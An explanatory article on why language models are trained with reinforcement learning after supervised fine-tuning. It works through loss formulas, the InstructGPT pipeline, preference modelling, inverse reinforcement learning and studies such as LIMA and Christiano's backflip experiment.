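# Why language models are trained with reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

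## How a model is trained first on examples and then on scores

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and developers train it in stages. During pretraining, it learns from a very large body of writing to predict each token (a word or a fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to give them higher probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Researchers have offered several reasons for adding RL after SFT, and evaluating them requires knowing what each stage optimises and where its data come from.

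### Continuing a text and answering a question

A pretrained model responds to a question by continuing the text. The most likely continuation is sometimes an answer, but often it is not. In *What Broke & Why*, an engineer's self-published account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) gives the example of a model that receives a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions in its training text tend to come in lists. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) recorded similar behaviour in GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had pretrained. When they showed it a short program and asked what the list named C was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and chose none. When they asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time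 to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story prompts and no story. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 answers the question about the program roughly half the time.

A pretrained model often has the ability already. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of the fine-tuned models, OpenAI suggested that fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out with prompts. It reasoned that fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. But pretraining does not push the model to favor the answer over other plausible continuations. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because the training captures the statistics of language while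 the user wants a task done.

### The objective for copying examples

SFT deals with the mismatch by changing the text that the model learns to predict. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ a demonstration, that is, an answer of $T$ tokens that a person or another model wrote for this model to reproduce. Write $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the demonstration. SFT minimises

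$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $D$ of prompts and demonstrations. If the model gives the next demonstrated token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the sum down, which means raising the probability of each token that the demonstrator wrote. Chaudhari and colleagues write out the same formula for pretraining, with ordinary text in place of demonstrations.

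Supervised fine-tuning is imitation, which researchers in robotics and control call behaviour cloning. The loss measures only how well the model predicts what the demonstrator wrote, not whether the answer is good, so a mistaken demonstration changes the parameters in the same way as a correct one. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the demonstrators' distribution of answers, with good and bad answers in the same proportions. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstration so far, never from text it generated itself.

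### The objective for earning a score

Reinforcement learning needs two more terms. A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability, and a reward is a number for how good an answer is. Yang, in *Post-training*, a Stanford lecture, uses the example of summarising a news story about an earthquake in San Francisco. One summary reports the earthquake, the minor damage and the absence of injuries, and earns a reward of 8.0. Another remarks that the Bay Area has good weather but is prone to earthquakes and wildfires, and earns 1.2. Suppose a policy writes the first a quarter of the time and the second otherwise. Its expected reward is 2.9. Reverse the proportions and the expected reward rises to 6.3, though neither summary has changed. Training looks for changes of this kind, and the quantity that it maximises is

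$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $D$ contains only prompts. The answer $y$ now comes from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $r(x,y)$ is its reward. The second term compares the answer's probability under the policy with its probability under a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of that ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, which is zero only when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. If an answer has a probability of 0.05 under the reference and 0.2 under the policy, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.39, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the KL penalty takes about 0.69 off that answer's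 reward. Ouyang and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference and added the penalty to stop the policy from over-optimising an imperfect score.

A practical obstacle remains. The reward may come from a person's judgement or from running a program, and neither has a derivative with respect to the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity that Yang derives in a few lines. Because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of the expected reward (leaving the penalty aside) is

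$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right]$$

The trainer can estimate the right-hand side by sampling answers, scoring them and averaging. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is also the direction in which an SFT step on a demonstration $y$ moves the parameters. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore applies the SFT update to answers the model wrote, with each update multiplied by the answer's score.

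In practice, the multiplier is rarely the raw score. In the mathematics experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning with fewer computing resources, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sampled several answers to each problem and subtracted the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. This made answers that scored above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers in a group score the same, every multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, also limits how far the policy can change in each update.

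### The three-step pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues combined the two objectives in a sequence that became the standard description of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hired about 40 contractors and applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, a family of models whose answers the contractors preferred to GPT-3's.

| Step | Prompts | Who produces the answers | What people add | What training produces |
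|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 | Contractors | The answers themselves | The SFT model |
| Comparisons | 33,000 | The models, mostly SFT versions | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt | The reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | The policy in training | Nothing further | The final model |

The middle step exists because the third needs far more scores than people can supply. Yang gives two reasons for its design. Asking a person to judge every sampled answer would cost too much, so developers train a separate reward model to predict the judgements. And people are unreliable when they put absolute numbers on a piece of writing, so the contractors say which answer is better and leave the numbers to the model. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. For each one, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, the reward model $r_\phi$ minimises

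$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that a person prefers the first answer. A difference of 1 corresponds to 73%, a difference of 2 to 88%. Since only differences matter, the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average. An answer with a positive reward is thus one that the reward model rates above the typical human demonstration.

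In the third step people drop out. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a number from the reward model. The developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the improved policy's answers and go round again, although most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from SFT models. (Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains the policy on the comparisons directly and skips the sampling.)

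Reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model rather than the pretrained one because of how the update is calculated, according to Verma. A model that has never seen the required format may fail at every attempt, and when every attempt scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. Some imitation beforehand gives the scorer a mixture of better and worse answers.

### Whose answers the model trains on

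The table's third column shows whether training is on-policy or off-policy, a distinction that matters in many of the experiments. Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as a person, a stronger model, or an older version of the same model. SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy, while the third step of the pipeline is roughly on-policy. It is not exactly on-policy because once the parameters change, the sampled answers no longer come from the current model. Thinking Machines corrected for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the model that sampled it. Verma describes a less obvious cause of the same problem, which is that the sampling software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities for the same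 text.

A model can train on its own answers without a reward. In on-policy distillation, a smaller student model writes an answer, and a larger teacher model provides its own probabilities for each token in that answer. The student still learns to imitate the teacher, but on text that the student wrote. Experiments that compare SFT with reinforcement learning usually change both the source of the answers and the kind of training signal, so a difference in results could come from either.

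### Where the score comes from

RLHF uses a learned reward, which is a neural network's estimate of what people would prefer. A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the final number with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or runs the unit tests on a piece of code, and returns pass or fail. The formula for $J(\theta)$ covers both kinds of reward, with a different $r$ for each. The objective Thinking Machines gives for its mathematics runs has no KL penalty, which is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to zero.

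*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Mellum 2 team chose verifiable rewards because every prompt in its reinforcement learning data could be checked unambiguously. This avoided the need for a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". A request to write a condolence letter can't be checked this way. Programmed checks can also fail. Verma points out that a verifier can't be flattered but that it is easy to write one that measures the wrong thing, and reports a run in which the training score held at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verifiable rewards and reward models still typically have different weaknesses, and a result obtained with one may not carry over to the other.

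### From 2017 to 2026

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is older than its use on chatbots. Researchers used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, in 2019 to train language models to continue passages in a chosen style, and in 2020 to train them to write summaries. InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions in 2022. From 2024 onward developers trained reasoning models on verifiable rewards, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

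That model was an exception. Reports from 2026 mostly still describe training on examples before training on scores, but with more stages in between. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes SFT, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning against a mixture of reward models, verifiers and signals of task success. The developers found that reinforcement learning consistently worked better after the distillation stage than directly after SFT, though their evidence comes from only one model, itself distilled from a larger one. They also collected training examples from the larger model's reinforcement learning runs and kept those whose reward passed a threshold, so scores had already shaped the examples that the smaller model learned to copy. Mellum 2 was trained in a simpler order, with SFT and then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, run separately for two versions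 of the model. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model whose developers alternated SFT and reinforcement learning, because continued reinforcement learning became unstable with their high learning rate and heavily off-policy data.

### The price of a score

People often complain that reinforcement learning is unstable. Yang's lecture describes PPO as computationally demanding, slow because of the sampling, and sensitive to its settings. SFT can process a whole demonstration in one pass, whereas reinforcement learning has to generate a complete answer, token by token, before it can be scored. Ouyang and colleagues report the compute used for the largest InstructGPT model in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day's work for a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. SFT took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, about twelve times as much. Both are small compared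 with the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

The extra computation seems to yield little information when measured in bits. A demonstration provides a signal at every token, while a policy-gradient method receives one number for the whole answer, often just pass or fail. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post on this problem, notes that an answer can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Thinking Machines estimates that with answers thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning provides roughly a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million scored answers; at one bit each, the scores would contain less than a megabyte of information in total.

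The count is crude because it measures how much information a signal could carry, and many of the bits in a demonstration presumably determine details of wording that no user cares about. But on these figures, SFT takes fewer resources, is steadier, and supplies far more information per answer. The case for adding reinforcement learning therefore depends on scores providing something that more demonstrations would not.

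## What example answers leave unsaid about preferences

A demonstration records one acceptable answer to one prompt. It doesn't show how much worse a different answer would have been, and a model in use mostly writes answers that no demonstrator wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave this as a reason to train on human judgements in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their supervised models, built at OpenAI to write short summaries of Reddit posts, had learned to predict the summaries that the posters had written. They argued that raising the likelihood of human text is a different goal from producing summaries that people consider good.

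"Learning to summarize from human feedback" gives three reasons why training a model to imitate human summaries differs from training it to write good ones. The likelihood objective treats important errors, such as invented facts, the same as unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also rewards the model for giving probability to every human summary in the data, including the poor ones. Finally, a model that continues its own text can drift into contexts unlike those it trained on, which is a separate problem caused by its lack of practice at continuing its own text.

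A demonstration shows one acceptable answer but does not rank the answers the demonstrator did not write. The SFT loss depends only on the probability the model gives the demonstrated answer, so it stays the same however the model divides the remaining probability among other answers. A model with a low loss may therefore deviate from the demonstrations in harmless ways or in serious ones.

### Two models with the same loss

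Suppose the prompt asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, and two models both give the demonstrated answer a probability of 0.5.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969" (the demonstration) | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| "The landing took place on 20 July 1969" | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1968" | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
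| **SFT loss** | 0.693 | 0.693 | |
| **Expected reward** | 1 | 0 | |

Suppose Model A and Model B each assign probability 0.5 to the example answer, so the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ for both. Model A puts the other half of its probability on a correct paraphrase, and Model B puts it on a false date. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a false one gets −1, the expected reward is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ for Model A and $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$ for Model B.

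The SFT update doesn't distinguish the paraphrase from the false date either. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as matching a target distribution at each position in the text. The target gives probability 1 to the demonstrator's token and 0 to every other token. If the model gives token $k$ probability $p_k$ and the target gives it $Q_k$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's logit (the raw number from which the model computes the probability) is $p_k - Q_k$. Model A begins with "The" half the time, and Model B ends with "1968" half the time. Counting the year as one token, the derivative is 0.5 in both cases, so the update pushes down the logits of the harmless word and the wrong year equally hard.

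Enough training on this one prompt would remove the difference, since both models would give the demonstrated answer every time. But users ask questions that are not in the data, and where the leftover probability goes matters a great deal there.

Xie and colleagues try to fix this within SFT by softening the target. Their method weights the demonstrated token in proportion to the probability the model already gives it, and fills in the remainder partly from a second, teacher model. They need the teacher because a low probability can mean either that the demonstrated token is a poor choice or that the model lacks the knowledge the demonstration is meant to teach. They report better results than the existing methods they tested, across all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset. The method works by adding information about the alternatives from outside the demonstrations, as we would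 expect from the argument.

### What a comparison adds

The usual way of turning comparisons into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for ranking things from paired contests. It gives each answer a single score and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

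For scores of 2 and 1, this comes to $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or 73%. The reward-model loss from the three-step pipeline is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 otherwise. Training on many comparisons adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages fit the observed ones as closely as a single score per answer allows.

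Comparisons distinguish the two Apollo models. Suppose 95% of raters prefer the demonstrated answer to the one with the false date, and raters split evenly between the demonstrated answer and the paraphrase. Scores fitted to these comparisons are equal for the demonstrated answer and the paraphrase, and $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ lower for the answer with the false date. If the demonstrated answer scores 0, Model A has an expected reward of 0 and Model B has −1.47.

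Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. This is harmless in the InstructGPT setting, where an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, because adding a constant to the score of every possible answer doesn't change which answer is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails, and proves that two reward functions that differ by a constant can have different best policies in such tasks while predicting identical preferences. For example, if a robot loses a point for every step it takes towards a door, its best policy is the shortest route. If every step earned two more points, its best policy would be to wander,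 but a rater comparing two stretches of equal length would make the same choice under either reward.

Under this model, the size of a score difference measures how consistently raters prefer one answer to another. A clumsy phrase that every rater dislikes therefore produces a larger difference than a false date that only half of the raters notice and mark down. Stiennon and colleagues found that likelihood treats serious and trivial errors equally. Comparisons can correct this fault, but only for errors that raters notice and weigh as the developers would want.

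### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one score shared by all raters, and treats disagreement as random variation. If 73% of judgements favour one answer, the fitted difference in scores is about 1, whether each rater picks that answer 73% of the time or 73% of raters always pick it and the rest never do. A policy that maximises the resulting score will give the majority's answer to both groups. SFT on demonstrations from the same people would at least have kept the minority's answer in proportion to its share of the demonstrations.

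A model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent some patterns of disagreement among raters. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers from best to worst as (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B). Two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, and the best fit gives every answer the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

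The contractors who compared outputs for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. To test whether a reward model learns something more general than its own raters' tastes, the researchers split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the unseen group. Separate raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did.

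These results suggest that the raters shared most of the preferences the reward model learned. They are weaker evidence about people in general, because the contractors in the five groups had all passed the same screening test and the separate set came from the same suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a particular group, and they leave open how such models behave on questions where people disagree about what the model should do.

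### Matters of degree and matters of right and wrong

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether training on explicit comparisons works better than imitation. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and their data consisted of pairs of texts, one better than the other. For imitation, they trained a model on only the better texts with the ordinary SFT loss, and counted it as correct on a test pair if it gave the better text a higher average log-probability per token. For preference modelling, they trained a model on both texts to output a score, using the loss described above. They divided the tasks into binary ones, where a text is right or wrong, and ranked ones, where quality is a matter of degree.

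| Task | Kind | What the model has to judge | Gain over imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | Ranked | Which of two summaries trained raters preferred | Large |
| HellaSwag | Ranked | Which continuation of an event is most sensible | Large |
| Utilitarianism | Ranked | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the character | Large |
| Code Correctness | Binary | Whether a Python function passes its tests | Little or none |
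| Lambada | Binary | Whether a completion of a passage is the correct one | Little or none |
| Four other ethics tasks | Binary | Whether an action or statement is acceptable, or fits a trait | Little or none |

The summary task had 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. On the ranked tasks, preference modelling's advantage also tended to grow with model size, and Askell and colleagues call the gains "rather stark". They explain that a developer who trains a model to imitate graded texts must either use only the best ones, and have few of them, or use many and teach the model to reproduce mediocre ones.

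In the most elaborate of the binary experiments, Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories, kept only each function's definition and description, had their models write new versions, and ran the tests on them. They then trained one model to imitate the versions that passed and another to score passing versions above failing ones. Given 100 new attempts at each unseen function, the two models ranked a working attempt first about equally often. An earlier study of mathematics problems had found that learning to tell right answers from wrong ones helped. Askell and colleagues suggest that their result differed because their imitation baseline was stronger. Their code models had already read a great deal of similar Python, and the mathematics study had used thousands of times less data.

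The Apollo example, with its true and false dates, is a binary case, and this experiment showed little gain on binary cases from also learning from bad answers. In the code experiment, the model fine-tuned only on working functions picked out working attempts about as well as the one that had also learned from failures. The Apollo example proves that the loss allows a model to put its spare probability on errors, but whether a trained model does so depends on how it generalises from all its other examples. The argument from missing preferences is stronger for summaries, advice and essays, where most candidate answers are acceptable and some are better. So far, the argument is only about ranking answers. Askell and colleagues expected a policy to improve roughly in proportion to the accuracy of the preference model that scored it, but they did not train any policies in this comparison.

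### Better answers at a worse loss

Ouyang and colleagues found more direct evidence while training the SFT models for InstructGPT. They trained for 16 epochs, or passes through all the demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first epoch, which is normally a sign to stop because the model is memorising its training set. But both the reward model's scores and human ratings of the answers improved with further epochs.

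A second team, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), saw the same thing in a different model. In *LIMA*, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 demonstrations and tracked its perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with the loss, on 2,000 held-out answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. As training went on, perplexity got worse, but ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher grades.

A likely explanation is that repeated training makes the model more confident. If the probability of an acceptable word falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss on a demonstration containing that word rises by 4.6, yet the model may now write a different acceptable word more consistently. The held-out loss can therefore rise even when a reader would not consider the output worse.

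The improvement came from more SFT, so the finding is not evidence against SFT itself. The loss failed as a measure of quality. Since both teams could no longer use it to decide when to stop training, they relied on judgements of the answers instead. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score, and Zhou and colleagues picked theirs by hand, using 50 development prompts.

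### Reading preferences off behaviour

Even a method designed to infer preferences from demonstrations may not be able to identify them uniquely. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the general task as observing an agent that behaves optimally and working out what reward it is pursuing. They identified degeneracy as a key difficulty, meaning that many rewards explain the same behaviour. The simplest case is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy is then optimal, so this reward is consistent with whatever the agent does.

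More observation of the same kind does not help, because the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about the optimal behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) makes this point and shows that the ambiguity can shrink to a constant in the special case where the agent's choices include a known kind of randomness and the observer sees it pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to several sources of data and shows that comparisons are also consistent with more than one reward, even with unlimited data. The sources differ in which rewards they leave undecided and in whether the differences between those rewards matter for the task.

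All of this assumes that the observed agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least errs in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Suppose a contractor writes that Apollo 11 landed in 1968. She may have wanted to be accurate and slipped, wanted to mislead and succeeded, or not cared and typed the first year that came to mind. Each explanation pairs a different reward with a different planner, but all three pairs produce the same sentence.

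The general proof takes one line. For any policy and any reward whatever, there is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. One would expect to escape by preferring the simplest explanation, and the main result of the paper is that this fails. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd explanations of any behaviour:

- the person wants nothing and acts by fixed rule;
- the person wants to perform exactly the actions observed, and does so;
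- the person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always picks the worst option.

A computer program for any of these explanations needs little beyond a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The sensible explanation, with real aims and recognisable human failings, is longer. To prefer it, the observer has to make assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and can't get those assumptions from the behaviour alone.

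Inferring preferences from comparisons also requires an assumption about how raters turn their preferences into choices. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, a rule that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call noisy rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people depart from this rule in systematic ways, and that repeated mistakes in one direction then mislead the inference. Still, someone asked to choose the better of two finished answers probably comes closer to the assumption than someone who has to write an answer, whose text also reflects her skill, her knowledge and the time she had.

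The difficulty of inferring a reward from example answers matters only when a developer wants the model to do better than its demonstrators or to behave well in situations they did not cover. SFT can copy the demonstrators without inferring a reward.

### Would more demonstrations be enough?

The two Apollo models had the same loss because the data contained a single answer. If half of the demonstrators instead write the paraphrase and none writes 1968, Model A's average loss is still 0.693. If Model B gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.01 and the false date 0.49, its average loss is $0.5 \times 0.693 + 0.5 \times 4.605 = 2.65$, and training will move it towards Model A. With unlimited and varied demonstrations, a sufficiently flexible model would learn the demonstrators' full distribution of answers and stop making errors that no demonstrator makes.

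The objection is correct and narrows the claim, because demonstrations do carry information about alternatives through how often each one appears. Frequency is some guide to quality, as Stiennon and colleagues found when all their models produced better summaries by always choosing the most likely next token than by sampling more freely. But it is an imperfect guide. If a tenth of the demonstrators get the date wrong and a twentieth write an unusually clear answer, a perfect imitator will produce the error twice as often as the clear answer. The Reddit data also contained only one summary per post, written by the original poster, which is far from the full distribution. Two or three comparisons can establish a preference that would otherwise take a great many demonstrations to infer.

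### A thousand good examples

Another objection is that although demonstrations contain little information about preferences, the model hardly needs more. A pretrained model was trained on reviews, corrections, arguments and marked-up drafts, so it may already represent the difference between a good answer and a bad one. Zhou and colleagues proposed a testable version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a few well-chosen examples should be enough to align it.

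LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta's LLaMa family, fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations with no reinforcement learning. On 300 prompts, crowd workers judged its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, a model OpenAI had trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMa model trained on 52,000 examples. In experiments on a smaller model, the quality and variety of the examples mattered much more than their quantity. Using sixteen times as many examples brought no improvement, while filtering them for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

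This was a striking result in 2023, and it still shows how well imitation can work when the pretrained model is strong. The comparison with DaVinci003 does not isolate the value of reinforcement learning, because LIMA was built on a different pretrained model. The 43% figure against GPT-4 includes ties, so GPT-4 won the other 57% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues also found LIMA less robust than commercial products. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit.

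The source of the examples also matters, because human preferences shaped the training set before training began. For the 400 of the 1,000 examples that came from Stack Exchange, the researchers took the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer to each only if it scored at least 10. Those scores come from the votes of thousands of readers comparing answers. Their preferences may account for part of the half-point gain from filtering, though the filters also removed answers for their length and style.

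Later work has disputed how much of alignment is superficial. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either the LIMA examples or 1,000 examples of a particular task (school mathematics or multi-step questions). The task-specific examples worked far better, so teaching a general style had left much of the model's ability unused. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defined superficial knowledge narrowly, as what a model can gain from adjusting only its last layer, which converts its internal state into token probabilities. Adjusting that layer was enough to make a model safe and non-toxic on the paper's measures, but the model still did worse than the fully aligned model on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

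Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute continues because the hypothesis lacks a precise definition and uses vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's parameters, and measuring its length in bits allows these to be compared. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every figure is an upper limit on it. Without adaptation, the models they tested solved 2.6% to 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. By the same measure, Chen and colleagues' last-layer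 method produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, which suggests that the gap Chen and colleagues found reflects their choice of layer more than the depth of the knowledge.

Before post-training, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored at most 58.4% on these problems, and scores levelled off only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, it reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. Post-training raised the best score and greatly shortened the program needed to get close to it. Part of this effect may come from the post-training data, which included training material for the same benchmark.

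These figures support the claim that a pretrained model needs little additional information to perform well. They also weaken the complaint that a score carries too few bits to be useful. If 4,358 bits are enough, several thousand pass-or-fail results could in principle supply them. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of searching for it. They searched by trying many settings and keeping the ones that scored best, which they could do because each of their tasks came with a way to score an answer.

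## Judging an answer is easier than writing one

Searching for a good answer by trial and error makes sense only if checking an attempt takes less work than producing a good one outright, which is true of many tasks. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some patience, but anyone with a pencil can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 do. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation–verification gap. If the gap is wide for the things people ask of a language model, a developer should get more from paying people to judge the model's answers than from paying them to write demonstrations.

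People who make this argument often run three claims together:

- judging an answer costs less than writing one;
- people can judge answers that they could not have written;
- feedback can make a model better than its demonstrators.

Someone who can judge an answer but couldn't write one may still charge more than a writer, just as a theatre critic who can't act may charge more than an actor. Even a cheap, competent judge is no help if the model never produces anything better than its demonstrators did.

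Simple arithmetic connects judging to improvement. Suppose contractors write a good answer with probability $p$, and a model that imitates them perfectly does the same. The model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater picks one. When exactly one of them is good, the rater picks it with probability $q$. The chance that the picked answer is good is then

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q \;=\; p + p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

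With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.73$, this comes to 0.40. If training brings the model up to the standard of the picked answers, another round takes it to about 0.51. The formula doesn't depend on whether the rater could write a good answer herself. She only has to pick the better answer more often than a coin toss would. At $q = 0.5$ the gain is zero, and below that the model gets worse. The gain is also zero when $p = 0$, however skilled the rater is.

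### A backflip that nobody could demonstrate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a way to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling robots with many moving parts and bodies unlike ours. Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A person can judge a backflip just by watching it, but to demonstrate one in the form that behaviour cloning needs, they would have to set the forces at the robot's joints from moment to moment.

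Christiano and colleagues' method runs three processes at the same time. The policy controls the robot and produces recordings. A program cuts these into clips of one to two seconds and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A neural network learns to predict the reward at each moment, so that each clip's total predicted reward fits the person's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to increase the predicted reward. To avoid wasting questions, the researchers trained several reward predictors and asked about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most.

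A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright after each one, from 900 human comparisons. These took less than an hour in total, an average of under four seconds each. Another simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and their evidence of success is a set of videos, since there is no official score for a backflip. They also tested the method on eight standard robotics tasks that do have a score, which they hid from the agent. With 700 comparisons, mostly from contractors who knew nothing about the method, the agent performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the score.

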